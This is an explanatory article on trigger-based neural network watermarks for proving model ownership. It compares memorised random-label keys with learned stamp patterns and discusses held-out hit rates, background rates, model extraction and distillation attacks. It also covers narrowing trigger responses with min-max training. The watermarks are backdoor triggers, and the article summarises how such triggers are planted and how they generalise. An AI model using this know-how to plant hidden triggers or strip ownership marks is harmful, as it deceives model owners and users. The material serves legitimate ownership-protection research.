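# Whether neural network watermarks generalise to unseen inputs, and what that means for proving model ownership

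## What a learned watermark is, and four meanings of "unseen input"

A neural network watermark is a secret behaviour that a network's builder trains into it to recognise copies later. The network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the program gives the right answers on a set of examples. *OVLA* (Fu and Li, 2023), a paper on testing for ownership, cites about 138 million weights for VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, and 175 billion for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Finding good values for so many weights takes data, computing time and specialists, but copying the file that holds them takes almost no effort.

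Neural network watermarking borrows from photographs, music and film, where a publisher hides a faint signal in the file. In *A survey of Deep Neural Network watermarking techniques*, Li, Wang and Barni (2021) explain that a network has room for a watermark because it usually has more weights than its task demands. Some owners write the watermark directly into the weights, but reading it back then requires access to them. Somebody who has taken a network is more likely to put it behind an online interface that accepts queries and returns answers. Researchers call a test that works through such an interface a black-box test. It can only detect a watermark that shows in the answers, so the network has to learn the watermark as it learns everything else. It may learn a rule that also applies to inputs outside its training data, or it may only store the owner's examples. How much the owner can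 later prove depends a good deal on which happened.

### The test in outline

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021) give a simple example in *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, an IBM patent. A network's owner takes photographs of cars from the training data, prints the word "TEST" on them and relabels them "airplane". The owner then trains the network on these photographs together with ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The trained network still labels a plain car as a car, but it labels a car with "TEST" on it as an airplane. Later a competitor opens a similar image-recognition service. The owner sends it a photograph of a car with "TEST" on it through the public interface, and the answer "airplane" suggests that the service is using the owner's network.

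The competitor's network is the suspect model. Each stamped photograph is a trigger input, "airplane" is its target response, and the stamped training photographs and their labels make up the trigger set. An independent model, meaning one known to have been trained without the owner's watermark, would most likely answer "car".

*Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (2024) gives the usual training objective for such a watermark:

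$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_W}\big[L(f_\theta(x_w),y_w)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $D$ is the ordinary training data, $D_W$ is the trigger set, and $L$ is a penalty that grows as the network's answer moves away from the intended label. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the trigger set counts. Nothing in the formula favours learning a rule over memorising examples, so a network that stored each stamped photograph separately and one that learned "TEST means airplane" could both bring the second term close to zero. The owner could not tell them apart from the training figures alone.

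For the check itself, Fu and Li write the standard condition as

$$\Pr_{x\in D_T}\big[\arg\max f(x)\neq T_L(x)\big]\le\epsilon$$

The share of trigger inputs $D_T$ that don't receive their target label $T_L$ must not exceed a threshold $\epsilon$ chosen by the owner. Gu and colleagues say one query is enough to detect a copy. That seems optimistic, since a single "airplane" label could be a classification error. Most black-box schemes instead count label matches over a set of secret triggers.

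### Three ways to take a model

The simplest way to steal a model is to copy its weights. Gu and colleagues consider an insider who leaks the file or malware that extracts it. The copy has identical weights, so it gives the same answer as the original to every input, including the triggers. Because the original triggers still work on such a copy, it hardly matters whether the network memorised them or learned a rule from them.

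A copier can also change the weights after taking them. Fine-tuning continues the training for a while on new data, either to adapt the network to another task or to remove a watermark. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) stresses that third parties can easily wrap a language model in their own interface, fine-tune it, or quantise it, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model takes fewer resources to run. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) adds pruning, which deletes weights that contribute little, and merging with other models. Fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning and merging all leave the suspect model with different weights from the owner's, and the owner can still examine it only through queries and answers.

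In extraction, the copier sends the network many queries, keeps the answers, and trains a separate network to give the same ones, without touching the original weights. With language models, the usual method is distillation, training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. AI companies also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own products. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used it illegitimately, drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The student has its own weights, so a watermark can reach it only through the teacher's answers.

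### Four meanings of "unseen"

Researchers who write that a watermark generalises to unseen inputs may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

The least demanding meaning is a new input with the same pattern, such as a car photograph that was never in the training data, with "TEST" stamped in the usual place. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, keep a "training watermark set" apart from a "testing watermark set", both with the same mark. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, do the same. They pasted a square of 5 by 5 pixels into the bottom right corner of 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave all of those images one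 target label. By their definition, verification uses a separate set of trigger images, and they report a success rate of 90.39%. The network was trained on about 500 photographs with the square, and it mostly responded the same way to new ones. Some watermarks can't be tested this way. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used abstract pictures with randomly drawn labels, which share no pattern that could be added to a new picture.

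It is harder for a watermark to respond to a changed pattern. Gu and colleagues explain that when the trigger is random noise, a network that memorises it responds only to the noise in the trigger set, while a network that generalises responds to any noise from the same statistical distribution. In *StealthMark*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested changed patterns on SAM, a network that outlines objects in images, after training it on medical images. Their target response is a slight shift in the probabilities that the network gives to pixels, which is too small to alter the outline but can be found by a separate detector. The test would therefore fail on a service that returned only the finished outline. The trigger was a small patch, and Yu and colleagues doubled its size, turned it by 30 degrees, or moved it to a corner where it had never appeared in training.

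With the original patch, the detector found the response on 98% to 99.9% of images across four datasets. Most of the altered patches worked about as well. The worst result was 81%, on colonoscopy images with the patch in a new corner, and the next worst was 91%, on retinal photographs with the patch rotated. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the network learned the concept of the trigger rather than just memorising the patch. It is decent evidence that the network had not tied the response to one exact size or place, but it also means that the network reacts to patches the owner never taught it. An owner who wants the response to be a private signature might not want that.

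An unseen input can also come from another domain, where the pattern stays the same but the kind of input that carries it changes. For example, the owner prints "TEST" on a pencil drawing and sends it to a network trained only on photographs, or asks a language model a marked question about tax law when the trigger set contained only questions about cooking. The field's use of "out-of-distribution" can be misleading here. Yu and colleagues call their experiment a test of "out-of-distribution" generalisation, though it alters only the patch. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* uses the same phrase for trigger inputs that are unrelated to the network's task from the start, such as abstract pictures. Neither use refers to whether a pattern learned on one kind of input works on another.

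The remaining meaning concerns a second network that a copier has trained only on the first network's ordinary answers. Every trigger input is unseen for this second network, including the owner's original trigger set. A copier who sends in photographs of cars, dogs and ships has no reason to send one with "TEST" on it, so the odd response never appears among the answers. Li and colleagues write that the copy should ideally inherit the watermark anyway, and their account of trigger inputs suggests how it could. When trigger inputs resemble the network's normal inputs, training pushes the network to use the same internal features for both, and a copy that reproduces the normal answers may end up with those features too. But the network can handle trigger inputs unrelated to the task with separate features, and a copier can learn little about those from ordinary answers.

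Fu and Li aim for nearly the opposite. In their scheme, the watermark stays dormant until the owner adds a secret set of numbers to the weights, so ordinary queries reveal nothing about it. They count this as protection because they worry that a copier could reconstruct the trigger from an extracted copy. But it also means an owner has no reason to expect the watermark in that copy, and checking for it would require the copy's weights anyway.

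Other designs put the mark in the answers that a copier trains on. DAWN, a system that Li and colleagues describe, returns deliberately wrong answers to a small, secretly chosen fraction of each client's queries, so that a copier unknowingly trains on trigger inputs. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) presents a method for language models in which the owner trains private templates into the way the model frames its conclusions, then looks for them in replies to natural questions outside the training data. A student model crossed the ownership threshold when only 5% of its distillation data came from the target domain. This result is useful to an owner, but it is easier to achieve than having a student inherit a response that never appeared in the answers it trained on, because here those answers can carry the mark.

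### Hit rates, background rate and the gap

Three figures are enough to tell a learned rule from a memorised list, at least for new inputs with the same pattern. All three are hit rates, that is, shares of trigger inputs that receive the target response. The hit rate on training triggers covers the trigger inputs in the owner's trigger set. The hit rate on held-out queries covers trigger inputs that the owner made by the same secret procedure but kept out of training. The background rate is the hit rate of independent models on the same queries. The generalisation gap is then

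$$\text{gap} = \text{hit rate on training triggers} - \text{hit rate on held-out queries}$$

To account for the background rate, Shafieinejad and colleagues subtract one chance hit per $|L|$ trigger inputs, where $|L|$ is the number of classes, or 10% for a ten-class network. This suits abstract pictures, which have no correct label. It is too high for a stamped car whose target label is "airplane", because an independent model will nearly always answer "car" and will answer "airplane" far less than one time in ten. For language models, the allowance can be too low. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* points out that unrelated models share public knowledge and may answer a natural question identically, so a target response that happens to be true would have a very high background rate. It is safer to measure the rate by running the queries on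 real independent models. Li and colleagues add that an owner can easily design a watermark that never fails on the owner's own network, but cannot guarantee that no independent network will ever pass.

The background rate also differs from the rate at which a watermarked network misfires on unmarked inputs. Yu and colleagues found that networks with a black-edge trigger misfired on 43% to 56% of unmarked colonoscopy images, which often have dark borders. This is a defect in the watermarked network, and it doesn't show how an independent model would respond to the owner's queries.

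Suppose two owners each watermark a ten-class image network and later test an exact copy of it. Owner A stamps a pattern on photographs from outside the target class. Owner B assigns a random label to each of a set of unrelated abstract pictures, then makes held-out queries the same way from new pictures and new random labels.

| Invented figures | Training triggers | Held-out queries | Background rate | Gap |
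|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner A, stamped pattern | 100% | 96% | 2% | 4 points |
| Owner B, random labels | 100% | 10% | 10% | 90 points |

Owner A's network has learned a rule. It gives the target response to 96% of stamped photographs that were not in its training data, while independent models do so only 2% of the time, when they happen to mistake something for the target class. Owner B's network has memorised its trigger pictures and their labels. On new pictures it does no better than an independent model, because no rule connects the pictures to their labels and any answer has a one-in-ten chance of matching. Owner B still has a case against an exact copy, which would match 100% of the original trigger labels, a wide margin over the 10% expected from an independent model. A significance test can measure the strength of that evidence for a given number of queries. However, Owner B has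 no way to produce new queries that work.

A small gap can't be judged as evidence of ownership without the background rate. If Owner A had found 100%, 96% and a background rate of 95%, the gap would still be 4 points, but the queries would be worthless as evidence because nearly every independent model would pass.

Researchers often publish only the hit rate on training triggers, which is the same for Owners A and B. Gu and colleagues recommend verifying with the watermark dataset the owner generated for training, which measures only that rate. Schemes that use abstract pictures as triggers omit a held-out rate by design, because the testing set is exactly the training set, as Shafieinejad and colleagues observe. In a footnote, Fu and Li distinguish between verifying on a trigger set from the training data and verifying on any inputs that carry the trigger pattern. They adopt the latter,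 which they call more general, so a success rate under their definition belongs in the held-out column.

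## Memorised keys and learned patterns

Owner B is fictional, but the example follows a real design by Adi and colleagues. They collected 100 abstract pictures and gave each a randomly drawn class as its target response. One picture in their paper, for example, is labelled "automobile". This is a memorised-key watermark, in which unrelated inputs and their random labels form the owner's key. A network can only store these pairs one by one. In a pattern watermark, such as the "TEST" stamp, any input with the secret pattern should receive the target response, so the network has a rule to learn.

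### A hundred pictures with random labels

Adi and colleagues trained the network on small batches of 100 ordinary photographs and added two of the abstract pictures to each batch. Two worked better than four or eight, they suspect because extra pictures interfere with the running averages that this type of network uses to rescale its internal signals. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, so one pass through it takes 500 batches and includes 1,000 appearances by abstract pictures. Each abstract picture appeared about ten times per pass, or 600 times over the full 60 passes, while each ordinary photograph appeared 60 times.

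They trained an 18-layer classifier this way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.3 million photographs in about 1,000 classes).

| | Accuracy on ordinary test images, without and with watermark | Hit rate on the trigger set, without and with watermark |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% and 93.81% | 7.0% and 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% and 73.67% | 1.0% and 100% |
| ImageNet | 66.64% and 66.51% | 0% and 100% |

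The watermark barely reduced accuracy. On the two smaller collections, Adi and colleagues also added the trigger set to an already trained network, and its hit rate was 100% too. The hit rates without a watermark are consistent with chance. With ten classes, about ten of 100 random labels should match, give or take three, so seven is within the expected range. With 100 classes, one should match, and with 1,000 classes, probably none.

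A new abstract picture gets no benefit from any of this training. Let $f$ be the watermarked network, $x$ the new picture and $y$ a label that the owner draws evenly from $C$ classes without looking at the network's answer. Then

$$\Pr[f(x)=y]=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Pr[f(x)=c]\cdot\frac{1}{C}=\frac{1}{C}$$

If labels are drawn at random from $C$ classes, a network is expected to match $1/C$ of them, whatever it has learned. With ten classes, even a model that calls every abstract picture a bird will match about a tenth of the labels, because about a tenth of them are "bird". *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for independent models. The argument applies equally to the owner's own network on held-out queries.

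Poursiami and colleagues also checked this by experiment. They generated 50 triggers from a secret key, using geometric shapes for image tasks and random numbers for the others, all with random labels. They then ran 36,000 trials on each of four datasets, testing triggers on models that had either no watermark or one made with a different key. With ten classes, chance alone should give 11 or more matches out of 50 in 0.935% of trials. The observed rate was 0.925% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.966% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). If the labels were properly random, the rates had to be close to this, so the trials test the key generator more than the models. On triggers from their own key, the neural networks matched between 49.7 and 50 out of 50 on average.

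### What random labels buy, and how fast the keys run out

To prove a claim, an owner queries the suspect model in front of a doubter, who then knows the queries and can retrain the network to answer them differently. Adi and colleagues chose a watermark that can never produce fresh evidence because it limits what the doubter learns. With a "TEST" stamp, one query reveals the whole watermark, since the doubter can print the same word on anything. The abstract pictures have nothing in common, so a doubter who has seen 25 of them knows nothing useful about the other 75. Adi and colleagues add that random pictures with random labels make it extremely hard to recover the triggers by working backwards through the network.

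The drawback is that the owner uses up part of the key with every public demonstration. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far luck can carry a count, gives a rough idea of how many pictures each one takes. If the owner lets a share $\epsilon$ of the pictures miss and wants the chance of a lucky pass to stay below $2^{-n}$, it is enough to show

$$|T|\;\ge\;\frac{n\ln 2}{2\,(1-\epsilon-1/C)^2}$$

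pictures. For ten classes, a 10% allowance for misses and $n=40$, or about one chance in a trillion, the answer is 22. A set of 100 pictures would cover four such demonstrations. After that the owner has nothing left to show, and cannot make more, because new pictures would have to go through training and the thief's copy is out of the owner's reach.

An owner can begin with a larger set, but Adi and colleagues write that the model's capacity limits the number of triggers and that accuracy will drop if the set grows too large. Their experiments all use sets of 100, so it isn't clear where the limit lies for a given network. They also sketch a protocol, built on cryptographic commitments, in which the owner reveals some of the pictures once and keeps the rest hidden through any number of later claims.

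Poursiami and colleagues show how stored triggers get in each other's way in a much simpler kind of model. Their hyperdimensional classifiers convert every example into a vector of 10,000 numbers. The most basic version adds up the vectors of all the training examples in a class to make one class vector, and then labels a new input by finding the class vector that points most nearly the same way. Suppose the owner adds a trigger with vector $h_k$ to its target class $R$ times. Its score against that class vector $\mathbf{c}$ is

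$$\langle h_k,\mathbf{c}\rangle = R\,\|h_k\|^2+\langle h_k,\mathbf{c}^{\text{clean}}\rangle+R\sum_{j\neq k}\langle h_k,h_j\rangle$$

where $\mathbf{c}^{\text{clean}}$ is the sum of the ordinary examples and $j$ runs over the other triggers with the same label. Only the first term is a memory of the trigger itself, and everything else is interference. The other classes have interference too, and it is sometimes enough to beat the memory.

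At an exposure of 1%, or one copy of a trigger for every 100 ordinary examples, this classifier matched only 3.0 to 7.7 of its 50 triggers on average, no better than chance. When Poursiami and colleagues raised the exposure, 15% was enough on MNIST and did little harm to accuracy. On a dataset of phone motion readings, the classifier needed 25% and lost a good deal of accuracy, and on Fashion-MNIST it still failed the stricter of their two tests at 50%. Two other versions, which adjust the class vectors only after a mistake, stored at least 47.7 of the 50 triggers on average at 1%. Capacity therefore depends heavily on how a model learns. Neural networks have much more room than one vector per class, but they too keep the owner's exceptions in the same weights as the ordinary task.

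### One mark on many photographs

An owner makes a pattern watermark as in the "TEST" example, by marking and relabelling a share of the training photographs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Watermark*, write the stamping step as

$$x'=(1-m)\odot t+m\odot x$$

Here $x$ is the original photograph, $t$ holds the pattern, $m$ is a mask that is 0 where the pattern goes and 1 everywhere else, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Training then runs as usual.

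At first the network classifies a stamped photograph of a dog as "dog", and training penalises this because the label is now "airplane". The network could reduce the penalty by treating the dog's ears as a sign of an airplane, but that would increase the penalty on the thousands of unstamped dog photographs in the training data. It also would not help if the next stamped photograph showed a ship. Only the stamp appears in all the marked photographs and in none of the unmarked ones. Adjustments that link the stamp to "airplane" therefore add up from one example to the next, while adjustments based on dogs or ships mostly cancel out.

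The class-vector arithmetic gives a rough picture of why this carries over to new photographs. Write the vector of a stamped photograph as $a_k+b$, where $a_k$ comes from the photograph and $b$ from the stamp. Poursiami and colleagues tested no stamps, but if an owner added $n$ such vectors to the airplane class, a new stamped photograph would score

$$\Big\langle a_{\text{new}}+b,\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}(a_k+b)\Big\rangle=n\,\|b\|^2+\text{interference}$$

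The stamp's contribution grows with every stamped training example, and a stamped photograph the classifier has never seen gets all of that contribution. A new abstract picture gets no such contribution because it was never added to a class vector. Neural networks do more than add up their examples, so this is only an analogy, but they have the same imbalance.

A pattern watermark also gives the network less to learn than a set of randomly labelled pictures does. A random choice among ten classes contains $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, so 100 random labels contain about 332 bits. The network has to memorise all of these labels and also tell the 100 pictures apart. For a pattern watermark, it has to learn only one label and what one stamp looks like, and doubling the number of stamped photographs doesn't add to this.

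### Hit rates on new stamped photographs

Guo and colleagues tested several published pattern watermarks as baselines for their own method, marking 10% of the training images each time. BadNets adds a small patch, Blended overlays a semi-transparent pattern, and WaNet slightly warps the image. On CIFAR-10, the hit rates were 100% for BadNets, 99.96% for Blended and 97.3% for WaNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, they were 100%, 99.97% and 96.14%.

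These figures very probably belong in the held-out column. Guo and colleagues also report how often an unmarked network misclassifies the same stamped images. For the patch, the rate is about 9% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on Tiny-ImageNet, almost exactly the marked networks' error rates on ordinary test images. A network usually makes far fewer errors on its own training images, so the stamped images seem to have come from outside the training data.

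Huang and colleagues, who pasted a small square on their photographs, write the held-out test as

$$1-\frac{1}{|E^T|}\sum_{i}\delta\big(\mathcal{M}_w(x_i^{ET}),\,y_i^{ET}\big)\le\Delta_2$$

where $E^T$ is the trigger test set, $\mathcal{M}_w$ is the watermarked network, and $\delta$ is 1 when the answer matches the target label and 0 otherwise. The left side is the share of held-out queries that miss, and $\Delta_2$ should be close to zero. Their own network missed 9.61%, which is not all that close. They marked only a tenth of the share of training images that Guo and colleagues did, and their classifier was weaker to begin with, at about 79% accuracy on ordinary photographs against about 91%. Either difference might explain the lower hit rate. They give no hit rate on the training triggers, so there is no gap to calculate.

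Even when the marked examples share a pattern, the network may not learn a rule from it. Some owners would rather not release a dataset with mislabelled images, such as a car labelled "airplane", because anyone who inspects it can spot the mistake. In a clean-label watermark, the owner marks only photographs that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The network then depends less on the mark, because it can predict the label from the content of the photograph. The Label-Consistent method distorts each photograph first to make its content harder to use. Guo and colleagues measured a hit rate of 99.98% for this method on CIFAR-10, but only 41.76% on Tiny-ImageNet. The rate for Sleeper Agent, another clean-label method, fell less, from 93.24% to 87.44%. Guo and colleagues attribute the general weakness of clean-label methods to competition from the target-class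 features in the marked photographs, especially in datasets with many classes or large images.

### Words, noise and unrelated pictures

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed three kinds of trigger: ordinary pictures with added content, pictures with added noise, and pictures unrelated to the network's task. *Neural Network Laundering*, a paper about removing watermarks, recreates all three. It labels every trigger "0" on MNIST and "airplane" on CIFAR-10. Marc Stoecklin of IBM, one of Zhang's co-authors, told TNW (2018) that the watermark lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.6% to 78.41%.

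The content mark is the "TEST" stamp again, and a network can learn it as a rule. With noise, a network may store the exact pattern or respond to anything similar, according to the IBM patent. The unrelated pictures look like the triggers of Adi and colleagues, but they all have the same label. Suppose an owner adds handwritten digits to the training data of a photograph classifier and labels every one "airplane". The network can learn that a handwritten digit means "airplane", and it will then give the same answer for digits it has never seen. If the unrelated pictures have no common trait, the network may store them one at a time, or it may learn to label anything strange "airplane".

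The random labels therefore do more than the strange pictures to prevent generalisation. If all 100 abstract pictures had been labelled "automobile", a network could have learned to classify abstract pictures as automobiles, and the owner could have made new triggers. Anyone else with an abstract picture could have done the same, which is a reason for an owner to avoid such a broad rule.

### From one street scene to ordinary photographs

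In the examples so far, the held-out queries are the same kind of picture as the training triggers. *Safe and Robust Watermark Injection with a Single OoD Image* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes a pattern that has to carry over from one domain to another ("OoD" means out-of-distribution). The method is meant for an owner who has a trained network but no access to its training data, for instance because the data are private or the owner bought the network.

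Their owner starts from one large public picture, such as a busy street scene, and keeps the choice secret. Cropping, rotating, shearing and recolouring turn it into a whole dataset of small patches. The owner stamps a trigger on 10% of the patches and continues training the network with the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{x\in\tilde{D}_c}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),f_{\theta_0}(x)\big)+\sum_{x'\in\tilde{D}_p}\ell\big(f_\theta(\Gamma(x')),t\big)$$

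The first sum covers the unstamped patches $\tilde{D}_c$ and keeps the network's outputs close to those of the original network $f_{\theta_0}$, which are used in place of the missing labels. The second sum covers the stamped patches, where $\Gamma$ adds the trigger and $t$ is the target class. The owner also perturbs the weights in the early passes to make the watermark harder to remove.

Yu, Hong and colleagues report one hit rate on the patches they used for training and another on ordinary test images with the same trigger. The training never included the test images, so the second figure is a held-out rate in a new domain. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column of the table is the rate at which unmarked networks gave the target response on the stamped patches.

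| Dataset and trigger | Training patches | Ordinary test images | Unmarked network, patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "Trojan watermark" | 95.66% | 97.68% | 4.87% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 by 8 square | 94.23% | 93.28% | 4.81% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 by 8 square | 87.61% | 70.24% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-100, near-invisible pattern | 58.34% | 70.46% | 0.02% |
| GTSRB, "Trojan watermark" | 75.13% | 74.35% | 2.20% |
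| GTSRB, smooth pattern | 94.42% | 13.29% | 1.45% |

On CIFAR-10 the rule transferred almost completely to test images. Unmarked networks gave the target response on only 6.39% and 1.61% of the same stamped images, so the stamps alone don't explain the result. On CIFAR-100 the near-invisible pattern produced the target response more often on ordinary images than on the training patches, so the gap is negative. The training hit rate is therefore not always an upper limit when the domain changes.

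The smooth pattern's hit rate fell from 94.42% on the training patches to 13.29% on the traffic signs. Another trigger carried over to the same collection with hardly any loss, so the difference between street scenes and traffic signs can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the network tied the smooth pattern to something else in the patches, but nobody has tested that. Yu, Hong and colleagues tried six triggers and recommended the two with the highest hit rates on the training patches, as long as accuracy fell by less than 3 points. On GTSRB this rule favoured the trigger that generalised worst.

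This matters less for their own purpose, since the owner verifies with patches from the secret picture and never needs an ordinary photograph. But they measured success on the same patches they trained on. They don't report results for new crops of the picture, which would be more useful to an owner who wanted fresh queries. New crops seem likely to work at least as well as pictures from another domain, though the smooth pattern is a reason not to assume too much.

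The hit rate also depended on the source picture. On CIFAR-10, crowded pictures of a city and of animals gave hit rates between 94% and 99% on the training patches, but a sparser picture of a bridge gave only about 71%. Yu, Hong and colleagues think a crowded picture contains more for a network to learn from.

### Teaching the right answer to hard pictures

The watermarks described so far all teach a network to give wrong or meaningless answers. Guo and colleagues object that this is harmful, because anyone who discovers the trigger can make the network misclassify inputs at will. Their domain watermark instead uses the correct label as its target response. The owner finds a style of picture that ordinary networks misclassify and makes the marked network classify it correctly. Here the owner is protecting a public dataset, so the suspect model is one that somebody may have trained on that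 dataset without permission.

The owner first trains a small image-altering network that restyles photographs. Let $z$ be the internal features that a classifier computes from a photograph, and $\hat{z}$ the features from its restyled version. The restyling network minimises

$$I(z;\hat{z})+\lambda_1 L_c(z,\hat{z})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one set of features reveals about the other. The term $L_c$ keeps the average features of each class close together, so that a restyled horse is still recognisably a horse. Meanwhile the classifier trains on both versions and tries to push the mutual information back up. The result of this contest is a style that is hard to read even for a classifier that has practised on it.

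The owner doesn't release any restyled pictures, because they look odd and a thief could find and remove them. Instead, the owner takes 10% of the ordinary photographs and changes each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale of 255, keeping the original labels. An optimisation chooses the changes so that a network trained on the altered photographs will learn to classify pictures in the hidden style. Another term in the optimisation discourages the network from improving on other unfamiliar styles, because the owner wants the skill to be unique to this dataset. Since the released data contains no restyled pictures, every one the owner later sends as a query is new to the network.

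On CIFAR-10, marked networks gave the correct label for 90.45% of restyled pictures, and unmarked networks for 13%. On Tiny-ImageNet the figures were 58.06% and 6%. The marked networks classified restyled pictures almost as accurately as normal ones, for which their accuracy was 90.86% on CIFAR-10 and 59.10% on Tiny-ImageNet. A network can't be expected to do better on restyled pictures than on normal ones, so comparing the 58% with the 100% hit rate of a patch is misleading. The gap between marked and unmarked networks is still smaller than for a patch, so the owner needs more queries to reach the same confidence.

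Guo and colleagues also tested whether learning one hidden style helps a network recognise another. They trained a network on data marked for a different style, then measured how much lower its confidence in the correct label was on restyled photographs than on normal ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 the confidence dropped by 0.79, compared with 0.80 for an unmarked network and 0.04 for the properly marked one. On Tiny-ImageNet the drops were 0.50, 0.67 and 0.10 respectively, so learning another style may have helped a little there, though not enough to cause a false alarm in their test. Their pictures of the networks' internal features are consistent with these results. An unmarked network already groups the restyled pictures of a class together, but far from the normal photographs of that class, while the marked network places them close to those photographs.

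A rule like this needs many examples. Guo and colleagues got promising results after marking 1% of the data, which is 500 photographs in CIFAR-10. *Domain Watermark* acknowledges that the method requires a sufficiently large share of marked data and can't protect a single image or a handful. Memorised keys don't need many examples, because a network can store one odd picture as easily as a hundred.

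The table below gives the hit rate an owner can expect on held-out queries. The first two rows follow from the watermark's design, and the others give the range of the measurements above.

| Type of watermark | What the network learns | Held-out hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pictures with random labels (Adi and colleagues) | A list of pictures and their labels | Chance: 10% with ten classes, 1% with 100 |
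| Unrelated pictures with one shared label (Zhang and colleagues) | A rule if the pictures have a visible trait in common, otherwise perhaps a list | High for new pictures with the trait, hard to predict without one |
| Patch, semi-transparent pattern or warping, with changed labels | The pattern means the target class | 90% to 100% |
| Clean-label pattern | The same rule, less reliably | 42% to 100% |
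| Pattern taught on patches of one outside picture, tested on ordinary images (Yu, Hong and colleagues) | The same rule, sometimes tied to the patches | 13% to 98% |
| Hidden style with correct labels (Guo and colleagues) | How to read one unusual style | Close to ordinary accuracy: 90% on CIFAR-10, 58% on Tiny-ImageNet |

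## When the watermark responds to more than it was taught

A high hit rate on new stamped photographs shows that a network has learned a rule, but the rule may be wider than the owner intended. For example, the network that labels any photograph with "TEST" on it as an airplane never saw "REST" or a white rectangle in the same place during training, so it was never penalised for labelling those photographs as airplanes too. The medical-image networks in *StealthMark* showed some of this wider response when they reacted to patches of double size and in new corners.

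### A thousand other patterns

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, measured how wide the response can get. They wanted to grade saliency methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's decision, rather than to study ownership. Grading these methods is hard because nobody knows what the right highlights are. In a stamped photograph, the stamp should be the right answer, but only if the network responds to that stamp and to nothing else.

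Ya and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on the traffic signs of GTSRB. They marked 5% of the training images with a small white square and gave all the marked images one target label. For some networks the square was always in the lower right corner, and for others its position was random. They synthesised 1,000 patterns for each of four networks. Every pattern started as random noise, and an optimisation adjusted it until photographs carrying it tended to receive the target label. The optimisation had access to the network, ordinary photographs and the target label, but not to the white square.

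They plotted each pattern's loss against its Chamfer distance from the white square. The loss is low when the network confidently gives the target label to photographs carrying the pattern, and the Chamfer distance measures how far the pixels of one shape lie from the nearest pixels of the other. Many patterns far from the square had significantly lower loss than the square itself, so the network was more confident of the target label for these patterns, which it had not been trained on, than for the one its owner had used in training. If the network had learned exactly the white square, the loss should have risen with the distance.

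Ya and colleagues suspect that the cause is the network's surplus capacity, and they leave the mechanism to later work. Another possible explanation is that a suitably optimised pattern can make a network misread pictures even if the network has no watermark. Ya and colleagues admit that telling such patterns apart from triggers is very difficult and perhaps impossible. They report no search on an unmarked network, so their plots don't show how many of the 1,000 patterns work because of the watermark.

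### Training against the strongest rival

An owner who wants a private signature could try to narrow the network's response during training. Ya and colleagues first tried a simple method. In each pass, they synthesised a rival pattern and penalised the network more heavily the further the rival lay from the true square. This worked on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, one search tool still found 424 effective patterns out of 1,000 after this training, and none overlapped the square enough to count as close to it. The rivals synthesised during training were mostly too weak to produce the target response or too similar to the true square, so penalising them had little effect.

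Their second method looks for the worst rival each time. Let $S(x)$ be a photograph with the true square, $S'(x)$ the same photograph with a rival pattern, $y$ the correct label and $t$ the target label. The search for a rival solves

$$\min_{S'}\;\sum_{x} L\big(f_\theta(S'(x)),t\big)+\mu\,|S'|$$

where $|S'|$ is the size of the pattern and $\mu$ sets how much size counts. The rival may cover at most 5% of the true square's area. The method also discards rivals that are too large or that produce the target response much less reliably than the square does, and then searches again. The network next trains on

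$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda_3 L\big(f_\theta(S(x)),t\big)+\lambda_4 L\big(f_\theta(S'(x)),y\big)$$

The first term trains the network on its ordinary task, the second trains it on the watermark, and the third trains it to give the correct label despite the rival. The search then repeats on the updated network, which may have a different weakness. Researchers call this a min-max problem because the search maximises the unwanted response and the training minimises it.

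To judge the result, Ya and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates with each of three search tools. They called a candidate effective if its loss was less than 1.5 times the true square's loss, and close if it overlapped the square by more than a set amount. The last two columns give the results for the three tools in order.

| Network | Accuracy | Hit rate, true square | Effective patterns out of 1,000 | Share of those close to the square |
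|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, usual training | 91.73% | 97.39% | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 42%, 19%, 10% |
| CIFAR-10, min-max training | 78.33% | 93.68% | 63, 12, 6 | 100%, 83%, 100% |
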